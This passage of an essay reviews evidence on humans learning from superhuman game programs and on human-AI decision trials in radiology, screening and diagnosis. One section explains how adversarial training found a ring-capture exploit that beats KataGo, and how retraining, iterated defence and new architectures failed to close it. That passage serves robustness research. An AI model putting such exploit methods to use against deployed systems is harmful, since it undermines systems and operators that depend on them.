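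Players with the program's tip also learned things it didn't tell them. For instance, a perfect solution requires the server to chop once, and they discovered this more often than the other groups did, although no tip mentioned it. This is some evidence of understanding, since they adapted the advice and combined it with their own experience. Another, simpler explanation is that once the server cooks twice, there are fewer sensible ways to arrange the rest. Researchers could test which explanation is right by giving players a kitchen with different workers and no tip, and seeing whether they look for the bottleneck. Bastani and colleagues showed the tip in every round, so their experiment doesn't measure what players would remember without it.

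Random assignment and large groups make it clear that the tip caused the improvement, whereas the cause of the grandmasters' gains is unclear. But the kitchen was simple enough for a program to calculate perfect play, and the main lesson fit into four words. AlphaZero's concepts may not be possible to summarize that way.

### Passing a discovery on

A machine's idea can become part of human knowledge only if the people who learned it from the machine can teach it to others. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025) describes an experiment in which several generations of players learned from one another. In some populations the first generation included machine players, while other populations had only people. Players in later generations chose a player to learn from.

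Of the 15 populations without machines, 14 never discovered the best strategy, while most of the populations with machines still had that strategy in the last generation. When players first had a choice of teacher, 90% chose a machine, and by the end every player's chain of teachers led back to a machine.

It probably matters that players could choose whom to copy. Suppose each learner has a 60% chance of picking up a strategy from someone who uses it. In a chain of five learners, each learning only from the one before, the strategy survives about 8% of the time. But with ten learners per generation, and with the next generation able to recognise and copy anyone who succeeded, the strategy disappears only if all ten fail, which happens about once in 10,000 generations. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* also includes a computer simulation that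 compares selective copying with random copying and varies how hard a strategy is to discover and to pass on.

The comparison with all-human populations is strong evidence that people can keep a strategy they would rarely have found themselves. It is weaker evidence that they understand it, because people can pass on a procedure for generations without knowing why it works. Changing the rules so that the old strategy failed would show whether the last generation had learned the idea behind it or only the moves. These experiments also involve short games, while professional Go players have had years to study and pass on what strong programs do.

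### Teaching in words

AlphaZero can't describe its plans, so Schut and colleagues taught with examples alone, partly to avoid the ways generated explanations can go wrong. They also point out that any description of a new concept will resemble old concepts, because it has to use existing words. A truly new concept may need a new word, since a grandmaster who hears that a plan "gains space" may mistake it for a familiar idea and miss what is new about it.

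Language models can at least try to explain, and a learner can ask them questions. Tao discussed the Jacobian counterexample with a chatbot, but he is an exceptional learner and did much of the explaining himself.

A model's explanation can fail to teach in two ways. It may give the wrong reason for a correct answer. For example, a model might solve a chess puzzle but explain the move as an attack on the king, when it works because of a pawn on the other side of the board. Or the explanation may be accurate but not help the reader with the next problem. Readers can easily miss either failure if the text is fluent.

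The grandmaster and kitchen experiments suggest a better test. One group of learners would get only the model's answers, a second would get the answers with explanations, and a third would spend the same time practising without the model. All three would then solve new problems on their own, immediately and again some weeks later. Some of these should look like the old problems but have a different answer, such as the queen sacrifice with the pawn on h7. If the second group did no better than the first, the explanations would not have helped people learn.

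### What makes a machine's concept learnable

A concept has to be within the learner's reach. Schut and colleagues chose grandmasters because they suspected that only people at the edge of human knowledge could go beyond it, and they used student networks that already played reasonable chess. A beginner would have no reason to find it strange that the bishop went to g5 and then back to e3. Donald Michie's "human window" describes a similar limit, set by how much a person can remember and calculate.

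A concept also has to make a noticeable difference when people use it. In the kitchen game, players saw within minutes whether letting the server cook had saved time, which persuaded many who had ignored the advice. Chess players may have to wait much longer to see whether a plan works. In one of AlphaZero's positions, most players would continue attacking Black's king, but the only plan that keeps White's advantage is to retreat the queen to c1 and regroup on the other side of the board. This takes many moves, so a player who tries it and loses may not know whether the plan or a later move was bad. Schut and colleagues suggest letting learners play their own moves against AlphaZero to find out why their preferred plan fails.

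People can learn an idea that seems implausible to them at first. The kitchen tip that surprised players most also helped them most, while the tip they readily accepted added little to what they were already doing. Choosing between the two tips by how many players followed them in the first round would have meant picking the less helpful one.

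## What records of play show about learning from stronger programs

Records of games can show what people still know months after learning from a stronger program, because archives keep professionals' moves for decades and the same people keep playing after the program appears. Neither the experiment with four grandmasters nor the kitchen game tested this.

Backgammon players were the first to learn from a strong program. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM wrote TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned by playing against itself. With certain opening rolls, such as a 4 and a 1, most experts used the 1 to put a single checker on a valuable point near home. The opponent might hit it, but otherwise the player could protect it on the next turn. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to move one of the two checkers furthest from home. Experts tried this, found that it worked better, and within a few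 years the old move had almost disappeared from tournaments. They had clearly adopted the program's move, but measuring how much their play improved as a result would have required a way to grade every move.

### Seventy years of Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion, by four games to one. Lee and other experts had expected him to win all five games.

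To find out how this affected professionals, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves from 1950 to 2021, taken from the first 60 moves of each game. They graded every move with KataGo, an open program far stronger than any person:

1. KataGo chooses its own move in the position.
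2. It estimates the chance of winning after that move, and after the move the professional played.
3. The grade is 100 minus the difference between the two, in percentage points.

A professional's move gets a grade of 97 if it would win 52% of the time and KataGo's move would win 55%. Average grades barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

Shin and colleagues also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier recorded game, and subtracted its number from 60. A game whose first new sequence comes at move 10 therefore scores 50. These scores tend to fall over time, because as the records grow, it takes more moves to reach a new sequence. But the scores jumped after the strong programs arrived, which means professionals were playing new sequences earlier in the game.

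The study's figures give only weak support to the suggestion in its title that players improved by playing new moves. Before the programs, novel moves scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so novel moves still scored about 0.09 points lower. Each game also has only one novel move among the 60, so novel moves directly account for only about 3% of the total improvement. The comparison doesn't test whether an early new move also helps by leading to positions that professionals handle better, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the improvement.

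### Seeing a program's moves or its evaluations

Professionals could study AlphaGo's games, but DeepMind didn't release the program. Leela Zero, an open-source program, came out on 25 October 2017. For any position, it shows candidate moves, the estimated chance of winning after each one, and the predicted continuation.

Shin, Kim and Kim (2021), in *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence*, used the gap between AlphaGo's victory and Leela Zero's release to separate the effects of the two events. They took 1.3 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020 and calculated how far each one fell short of Leela Zero's choice. The average shortfall was 3.52 percentage points. It hardly changed in the 19 months after AlphaGo's victory, but fell clearly once players could use Leela Zero.

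The study also used South Korea's compulsory military service as a natural experiment. Men must serve for 18 to 24 months, and players in the army had little time to study and no powerful computer. Their shortfall stayed roughly flat while other players' shortfall fell. But soldiers could enter at most one tournament a month and had less contact with other professionals, so they lacked more than access to the programs. They also played so few games that the study could have missed a modest improvement.

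Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that players learned once they could see a program's reasoning process. "Reasoning" overstates what Leela Zero shows, which is numbers and continuations without reasons. A simpler explanation is that players had only a limited number of AlphaGo's games, but could use Leela Zero to analyze any move, including their own bad ideas.

Leela Zero gave Go players immediate feedback on every move. A doctor may wait months to find out whether a diagnosis was right, so doctors might learn much more slowly from a machine that is just as far ahead of them.

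### Which players improved, and when in the game

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, analysed 749,190 moves, the first 30 of each of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. They date the change to February 2017, when an earlier program called Leela adopted a method similar to AlphaGo's. Before then, a professional's average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss was about 0.76 points smaller. The improvement grew gradually, from about 0.2 points in the first quarter to as much as 1.3, so the timing makes it hard to tell whether Leela or Leela Zero mattered more.

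Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. The older players used programs too, so this difference understates how much the programs helped younger players. Professionals in China and South Korea also improved more than those in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower.

Weaker players gained the most in percentage points, as Choi and colleagues emphasise, but the proportional gains were similar. The weakest fifth cut their shortfall by up to 49.3%, and the strongest tenth by up to 44.8%. Players also made about a third fewer serious errors, meaning moves that lowered their chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points.

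The gains were largest in the opening. Younger players improved by an extra 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves of a game, but by only an extra 0.05 over the first 180. Shin, Kim and Kim similarly found improvement only in each player's first 50 moves. Choi and colleagues think programs help most in the opening because there are so many possible continuations that players used to rely on convention. But opening positions also recur far more often than later ones, so professionals could have produced the same pattern just by memorizing the programs' openings.

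### Have players only memorised openings?

Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation account in several ways:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had improved as well.
- By move 21, 99% of games have left every earlier sequence in the records. Professionals also improved at moves 21 to 50.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred moves. These replies had improved too.
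- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself, and dated them just before AlphaGo's victory. Moves that professionals had copied from such games would then no longer count as novel, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

Professionals are therefore very unlikely to be mostly reciting whole sequences. But these tests can't rule out memorisation on a smaller scale. Players learn standard sequences for a single corner of the Go board, which they can use even if the rest of the board is new. For example, teachers used to warn against invading a corner very early at the point three lines from both edges, but strong programs often do this, and now professionals do too. Players can also memorise how to punish a common mistake. And a move that KataGo narrowly ranks second may be one that players learned from another program. All of these would improve the grades in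 the first three tests.

Memorised patterns are also a normal part of expertise, as Chase and Simon found in chess. Go players still need judgement to choose the corner sequence that suits the other three corners. Researchers could test for this judgement, as with AlphaZero's queen sacrifice, by changing distant stones so that a different corner move becomes best.

An anecdote from chess describes people going beyond what a program showed them. In The Gradient's *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster who co-wrote a book about AlphaZero's games, recalls an idea described by Peter Heine Nielsen, who helped world champion Magnus Carlsen prepare. The team had found it by thinking about what AlphaZero favoured, but Sadler had never seen AlphaZero play anything like it. The anecdote doesn't show how good the idea was, but if it never appeared in AlphaZero's games, the team can't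 have memorised it from them.

Sadler's own method leaves much of the work to the person. He has programs play many games from the same position, then looks for what the successful games have in common, such as an early exchange of queens. He says programs bring out the key points of a position "but never the actual key point itself".

### Grading players with the programs they copy

The Go studies share the weakness of grading players with the type of program those players train with. Choi and colleagues used Leela Zero, which may have tendencies that make no difference to the result of a game between people. Players who picked up those tendencies would score higher without playing any better.

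Wins and losses, which don't depend on the grader, suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 to 2019. After adjusting for other differences, Choi and colleagues estimate that younger players' chances of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points. They attribute about a fifth of this increase to better opening moves.

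A program's estimate also assumes very strong play for the rest of the game, which a person may not manage. Sadler says that assistants in a world championship match therefore have to turn a program's suggestions into advice their player can use. If a professional rejects KataGo's top-rated move because the follow-up is too difficult, they get a lower grade but may be making the right decision.

Cheating can also raise grades. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) applies a similar measure to a match between professionals in which AI-aided cheating occurred. But cheating is a poor explanation for the overall trend, because a cheat can consult a program at any stage of a game, while the improvement fades after the opening.

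### Chess computers as training partners

Nobody assigned Go programs to players at random, and the open programs reached almost everyone at about the same time. Chess computers spread less evenly. Shops in Western Europe sold them from 1977, but Soviet players mostly had to wait until after 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to study more than 50,000 players and 1.6 million tournament games between 1970 and 2000. Western players pulled ahead after 1977 and Soviet players started to catch up after 1989, as we would expect if the computers helped.

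Early chess computers were better opponents for someone playing White, and players with access to them improved more with White than with Black. Much else changed for Soviet players in those years, including their freedom to travel, but more travel should have helped with both colours. Players who lived where there were few chess events benefited most from the computers, which suggests that they substituted for human opponents.

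Only players weaker than the computers available at the time improved. This may explain why Choi and colleagues found no improvement in Go after the release of Crazy Stone in 2015. Crazy Stone's Elo rating was just below 2,000, while the best human players were rated about 3,800, so it was far too weak to be a useful opponent for professionals.

Gaessler and Piezunka found that access to a computer for training also made players worse at exploiting an opponent's blunders. Computers don't lose concentration and make careless mistakes as human opponents sometimes do, so people who trained with computers got less practice at punishing such mistakes.

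### An idea that superhuman programs lacked

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo. The program learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones around a smaller group, then surround the ring and capture it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring.

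The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and co-author, learned its strategy by studying records of the program's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

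Pelrine also beat Leela Zero, and other people have used the strategy against several more programs. The attacking program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, probably because it was still predicting KataGo's replies. Pelrine had therefore learned an idea he could adapt to a new opponent, which is much clearer evidence of understanding than an improvement in average grades.

Here a program discovered a concept that people could learn quickly but much stronger programs lacked. A network can therefore judge ordinary positions better than any person and still miss something simple in unusual ones. Its track record covers only the types of position that have come up in its games, and many enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo without exploiting this weakness. KataGo also graded the 5.8 million moves in the study by Shin and colleagues. The weakness probably made little difference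 to the study's averages, because such rings seldom arise in normal games and the study counted only the first 60 moves of each game.

KataGo's developers responded by including positions with such rings in its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- **Training on examples.** The improved KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But a newly trained attacker beat the version from May 2024 in 56% of games, using a larger ring, even when KataGo searched very deeply.
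- **Repeated rounds of attack and defence.** After nine rounds, KataGo could beat nearly all the earlier attackers. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power that had gone into the defended program, still won 81% of games when KataGo searched less deeply.
- **A different type of network.** Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which processes the board in another way. The resulting program also lost to attacks that used rings.

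People find the new versions of the attack about as easy to defend against as the old one, and can quickly explain the defence to a beginner. The defended networks kept failing when the size or shape of the ring changed. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training causes this, because a program is unlikely to discover a blind spot that its only opponent shares.

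## Controlled trials of people and machines deciding together

Anyone who knows the ring strategy in Go can see a danger that KataGo, a far stronger player, misses. A person can therefore help a machine that is better overall, provided the two make different mistakes. Simple arithmetic shows how different the mistakes have to be, and controlled trials show how often people benefit.

### When the weaker judge still helps

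Suppose a program and an estate agent each estimate what a house will sell for. Neither is too high or too low on average, but any single estimate can be wrong. The spread (standard deviation) of the errors is s_m for the program and s_h for the agent. Their errors may be correlated, for instance because both overvalue houses with new kitchens. The correlation r is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together.

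If a combined estimate gives the agent a weight of w and the program a weight of 1 − w, the square of its spread is

w²·s_h² + (1 − w)²·s_m² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_m·s_h.

This is smallest when

w = (s_m² − r·s_m·s_h) / (s_m² + s_h² − 2r·s_m·s_h).

The denominator of this fraction is positive, so the agent should get a positive weight only if the numerator is also positive, which means r is below s_m/s_h. If the program's errors are half as large as the agent's, the agent helps only if the correlation is below 0.5.

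Suppose the program's errors have a spread of s_m = 1 and the agent's a spread of s_h = 1.5, in units of $10,000, with a correlation of r = 0.3. The best weight on the agent is then 0.55/2.35, or about 0.23. If the program estimates $300,000 and the agent estimates $320,000, the best combined estimate is about $304,700. Its spread is about 0.93, only about 7% smaller than the program's alone. Weighting the two estimates equally gives a spread of 1.02, slightly worse than ignoring the agent. In general, giving the agent more than twice the best weight is worse than giving the agent none.

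If the agent's spread is 4 instead, the agent helps only if r is below 0.25, and here r is 0.3. The formula gives the agent a weight of about −0.01, so in practice it is better to use the program's estimate alone. If the agent's errors were unrelated to the program's, the agent would still get a weight of about 0.06 with the same spread.

Steyvers and Kumar (2023), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe a similar limit for classification tasks, such as sorting images into categories. Combining a person's and a machine's answers can be more accurate than either alone if the gap in their accuracy stays below a threshold, which depends on how correlated their predictions are. They also point out that a partnership may fail to beat both because there is nothing to gain from combining the answers, or because the person fails to use what the machine offers. Researchers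 can tell these apart by using a formula to combine the person's and machine's independent judgements, then comparing the result with what people decide after seeing the machine's advice.

A person who relies on the machine selectively can also do better than one who gives its estimates any fixed weight. An agent who knows that the program has no data on flood damage can ignore its estimates for flooded houses and follow them for the rest.

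### Formulas against clinicians

Psychologists were comparing human judgement with formulas long before neural networks were useful. In these studies, a clinician makes a prediction by thinking over a patient's history, test results and interview ratings, while a formula makes one by combining the data in a fixed way. Paul Meehl reviewed between 16 and 20 such studies in 1954, and in all but one the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better.

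Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later collected 136 studies and found that the formula was almost always equal to or better than informal judgment. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and had little or no advantage in the rest. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) concludes that Meehl's early verdict has held up.

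These studies show whether clinicians or formulas are more accurate, but not whether the two would do better together. Combining a formula with a less accurate clinician can still improve on the formula alone if their errors are different enough. This is more likely when the clinician knows something that nobody entered into the formula than when both work from the same file.

### What 106 experiments found

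*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023 and gave 370 comparisons. The AI systems are therefore at least three years old, so most of the results are of little use for judging what current models can do. They are more useful for understanding how people use advice.

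To compare such different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so the experiments showed no overall synergy. They did show clear augmentation, since people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores on a task have a standard deviation of 10 points, these effects are a loss of 2.3 points and a gain of 6.4 points.

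The average hides large differences:

| Comparison | Synergy (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Deciding between given options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Person better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

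The gain for creative tasks comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally between people and AI because some parts need insight and others are routine parts that AI can fill in. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person made the final choice.

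The difference between the last two rows is larger. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate it with experiments by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks. People alone recognised birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. If the errors of people and the AI were independent, at least one of the two would have been right for about 95% of the birds and 88% of the reviews. People with the AI came close to that limit for birds but fell well short for reviews.

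Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This is plausible, since someone who can barely tell fake reviews from real ones has little basis for judging the AI's advice. But a fixed habit would produce the same pattern. Suppose people always give their own estimate a weight of 0.77 and the machine's 0.23. If their errors have a spread of 1, the machine's have a spread of 1.5, and the correlation between them is 0.3, these weights are the best possible, and the combined spread is 0.93. If we swap the two spreads, the same weights give about 1.24, which is better than the person alone (1.5) but worse than the machine alone (1). So people may do badly with a stronger machine just because they give its estimates the same weight as a weaker machine's.

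Showing people how confident the AI was and explaining its answer made no significant difference on average, though researchers had studied both a great deal. The meta-analysis leaves out tasks that a person or a machine can't do alone, because the pair then can't be compared with each working separately.

### Whether people got a chance to learn

Over-reliance means following a machine's advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement, or a further check, would have been better. Under-reliance means rejecting the advice when it is right. To avoid both, people have to learn when the machine is reliable, but most experiments gave them little opportunity to do so.

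*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 papers gave any participants such feedback. Kahneman and Klein would not expect anyone to develop a reliable intuition about the AI under these conditions.

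Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. Synergy averaged +0.30 when people got both explanations and feedback, but −0.31 when they got explanations without feedback. Without explanations, feedback seemed to make no difference. An explanation may make a wrong answer more convincing unless people also learn how often answers with such explanations are wrong.

None of the experiments varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so those with feedback may have differed in other ways. The +0.30 comes from only 24 comparisons, and its plausible range runs from −0.18 to +0.48. The difference kept the same direction when Berger and colleagues adjusted for other features of the experiments one at a time, but they say only new experiments can show whether feedback causes synergy.

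In three studies with case-by-case data, people learned to follow an AI that was better than they were, provided they had some signal to learn from. This reduces the loss from combining people with AI, but someone who follows the AI every time can only match it. To do better than the AI alone, people have to learn when not to follow it.

Other experiments suggest that people can sometimes judge when to rely on an algorithm. In a well-known line of research, people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes preferred human judgement, even though the algorithm was more accurate. But Steyvers and Kumar note that these participants chose only once and never learned how their choice had affected their results. In later experiments, people chose repeatedly, case by case. They took account of their own confidence, the AI's reported confidence and its overall accuracy, and in one study their strategy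 was close to the best possible. Even without feedback, people could judge an AI by checking its answers on questions where they were sure of their own. However, these were fairly simple laboratory tasks, and professionals have to combine more complicated evidence.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of how experts go wrong. In it, 227 professional radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays. They saw some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had judged the same cases served as the right answer.

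The AI, a neural network published in 2019, was given only the X-rays, but its predictions were still more accurate than those of 78% of the radiologists. Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a random patient with a condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The AI's accuracy was 0.85, and ideally combining its predictions with the radiologists' would have raised this only slightly, to 0.88.

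Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions moved their own estimates towards them, but on average their accuracy stayed the same. Seeing the clinical history did make them more accurate, which shows that they could use information the AI lacked. The AI's predictions improved their accuracy when the predicted probability of a condition was close to zero, and reduced it when the probability was in the uncertain middle range.

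Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update probabilities. It uses odds, so that a probability of 20% becomes odds of 1 to 4. Someone who combines two pieces of evidence correctly starts from the odds they would give on their own evidence and multiplies them by a factor for whatever the second piece adds. The model allows people to give each piece too much or too little weight:

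log(reported odds) = b × log(factor for the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds).

If a radiologist reasons perfectly, b and d are both 1, and the factor counts only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues estimated b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view. The data also best fitted a model in which the radiologists treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray.

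Suppose that 20% of patients have a certain condition, which is odds of 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The AI also gives a probability of 50%, which is 4 times the starting odds. If the AI found something new, the radiologist should multiply her own odds by 4 and report 80%. If it only responded to the same shadow, she should stay at 50%. With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, she would report about 59%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second.

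Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI's predictions sometimes did harm, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate. But a radiologist who counts the same evidence twice can move in the wrong direction. This seems to have happened when the AI gave probabilities between 20% and 60%. Radiologists raised their estimates when, on average, they should have lowered them.

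The radiologists' accuracy here means agreement with five experts, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Agarwal and colleagues got similar results when they defined the right answer in other ways. The AI's scores come from an older system, and newer ones may be more accurate or may also take the clinical history into account. Radiologists could easily make the same errors with newer systems, although training or feedback might reduce them.

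### Dividing the cases

If people are bad at combining their own judgment with a machine's prediction, one alternative is to let the person or the machine decide alone. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction, the cost of a radiologist's time and the cost of missing a condition. For one common finding, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed condition costs less than $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should be involved in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. Radiologists who combined the evidence perfectly should see the prediction far more often.

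Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on the study, and the cardiologist Eric Topol have argued for separating the roles of AI and radiologists in general. "We're stuck between distrust and dependence", Rajpurkar said in a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). But the calculation relies on past cases, and radiologists might behave differently if they knew they were only getting the cases the AI found difficult. Few experiments have tested such a division directly. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three that assigned separate parts of a task to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was +0.22, but the confidence interval included a substantial loss.

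In MASAI, the largest similar trial, about 106,000 Swedish women had breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so MASAI combined division of labour with advice.

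*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the earlier results, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the control group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports a 44% reduction in radiologists' reading work.

Finding more cancers isn't enough to show that screening has improved, because some of the additional ones might never have caused harm. Trials should also count interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial ruled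 out an increase of 20% or more, as it was designed to do, but it didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers.

Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the control group, while 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a negative result in both. The difference in cancers caught overstates the benefit of AI if some of the extra cancers were harmless, because those count as successes. Screening detected 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Many of the remaining extra cancers may be ones that the next round of screening would have found. The trial didn't measure deaths or how many women received treatment they didn't need.

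MASAI is strong evidence that one radiologist with the program can replace two for most women, at least as far as the trial could measure. It can't show synergy, because no group's scans were read by the program alone, or separate the effect of sorting the cases from the effect of the marks. In a news release quoted by AJMC, the lead author, Jessie Gommers, said the results potentially justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists, a more modest claim than saying it can replace them.

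The version of Transpara used in the trial is also out of date. On Norwegian data, it gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, while a newer version gave it to 93.5%, so fewer cancers would depend on a single reader with the newer version. Both versions gave the top score to roughly 45% of interval cancers.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Reading by all three was better than conventional reading. This arrangement prevents the AI's errors from influencing the radiologists' first readings, which should keep r lower than if they had seen its marks. However, it takes more of their time than the MASAI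 method.

### Advice that is easy or hard to check

A doctor has to steer the camera in every colonoscopy, so the doctor and the machine can't divide the cases. A program can analyse the video and mark possible adenomas, growths that may turn into cancer. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 685 patients in which doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the program and 40.4% without it. Most of the additional adenomas were small. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% with the program and 20.3% without it. Neither trial measured whether fewer patients later developed cancer.

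When a program marks a possible growth on the screen, the doctor can check it by looking at that spot again, and may have missed the growth only because they were looking elsewhere. This probably makes a mark easier to use than a probability, which the doctor has to weigh against their own estimate.

Language models give advice that takes more work to check. Sánchez searched for studies up to August 2026 and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so there was no clear augmentation. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done much better by copying its answers.

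This looks like severe under-reliance, though some physicians may have asked the model poor questions and got worse answers than the researchers did. Written cases also favour the model, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Newer models have replaced GPT-4, which came out in 2023, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The studies Sánchez collected don't show whether physicians use current models any better, but he selected them by himself and excluded preprints, so he may have missed trials of newer models.

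Physicians can also rely on a language model too much. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from the model misled physicians despite their training in AI. In another experiment, the accuracy of people reading mammograms fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong, even though they could look at the images themselves.

Such experiments show that over-reliance happens, but not whether the advice does more harm than good. Suppose physicians are right 75% of the time alone, 90% of the time with correct advice and 45% of the time with wrong advice. If researchers make half of the advice wrong, the physicians' average falls to 67.5%, so the model seems to make them worse. If the model is wrong in only 10% of cases, they average 85.5%, better than they do alone.

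## How partnerships change as the machine improves

Trials like these can only test people with the machines available at the time. To see how long people keep contributing as the machine improves, researchers have to follow a partnership over time. Chess has one of the longest records of such a partnership.

### Chess with a computer at hand

Garry Kasparov played 32 chess computers at once in 1985 and won every game. Twelve years later he lost a match to IBM's Deep Blue. In 1998 he tried playing with a computer instead of against one, in a format he called Advanced Chess. *The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) describes his match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, where each player had a PC running a program of his choice. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 in ordinary rapid chess, but with computers they drew 3–3. Kasparov attributes the draw to the programs catching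 tactical mistakes for both players, which cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

Ten games between two people are weak evidence, and the players had little time to consult their programs. No computer played alone, so the match couldn't show whether a player and a program together were stronger than the program by itself. Matches in this format continued in León for some years. According to *The Rise and Fall*, a history on a personal website, Viswanathan Anand won from 1999 to 2001 and Vladimir Kramnik in 2002. Both were among the best players in the world without a computer, so chess skill probably still mattered.

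In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, which anyone could enter with any combination of people and computers. Kasparov reports that people with computers dominated even the strongest computers playing alone. Hydra, a machine built specially for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers and were good at getting the machines to examine the right positions deeply. They beat grandmasters who had better machines. Kasparov concluded that weak players with a good process for working with computers can beat both a strong computer alone and strong players whose process is worse.

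The tournament is better evidence of synergy than León was, because some computers also competed alone. The conclusion about process is weaker because it depends on one team's win in one event, and a good team of amateurs could have finished first partly by luck. Nobody had the amateurs' computers play the same opponents unattended, which would have shown how much the two people added.

### When nearly every game is a draw

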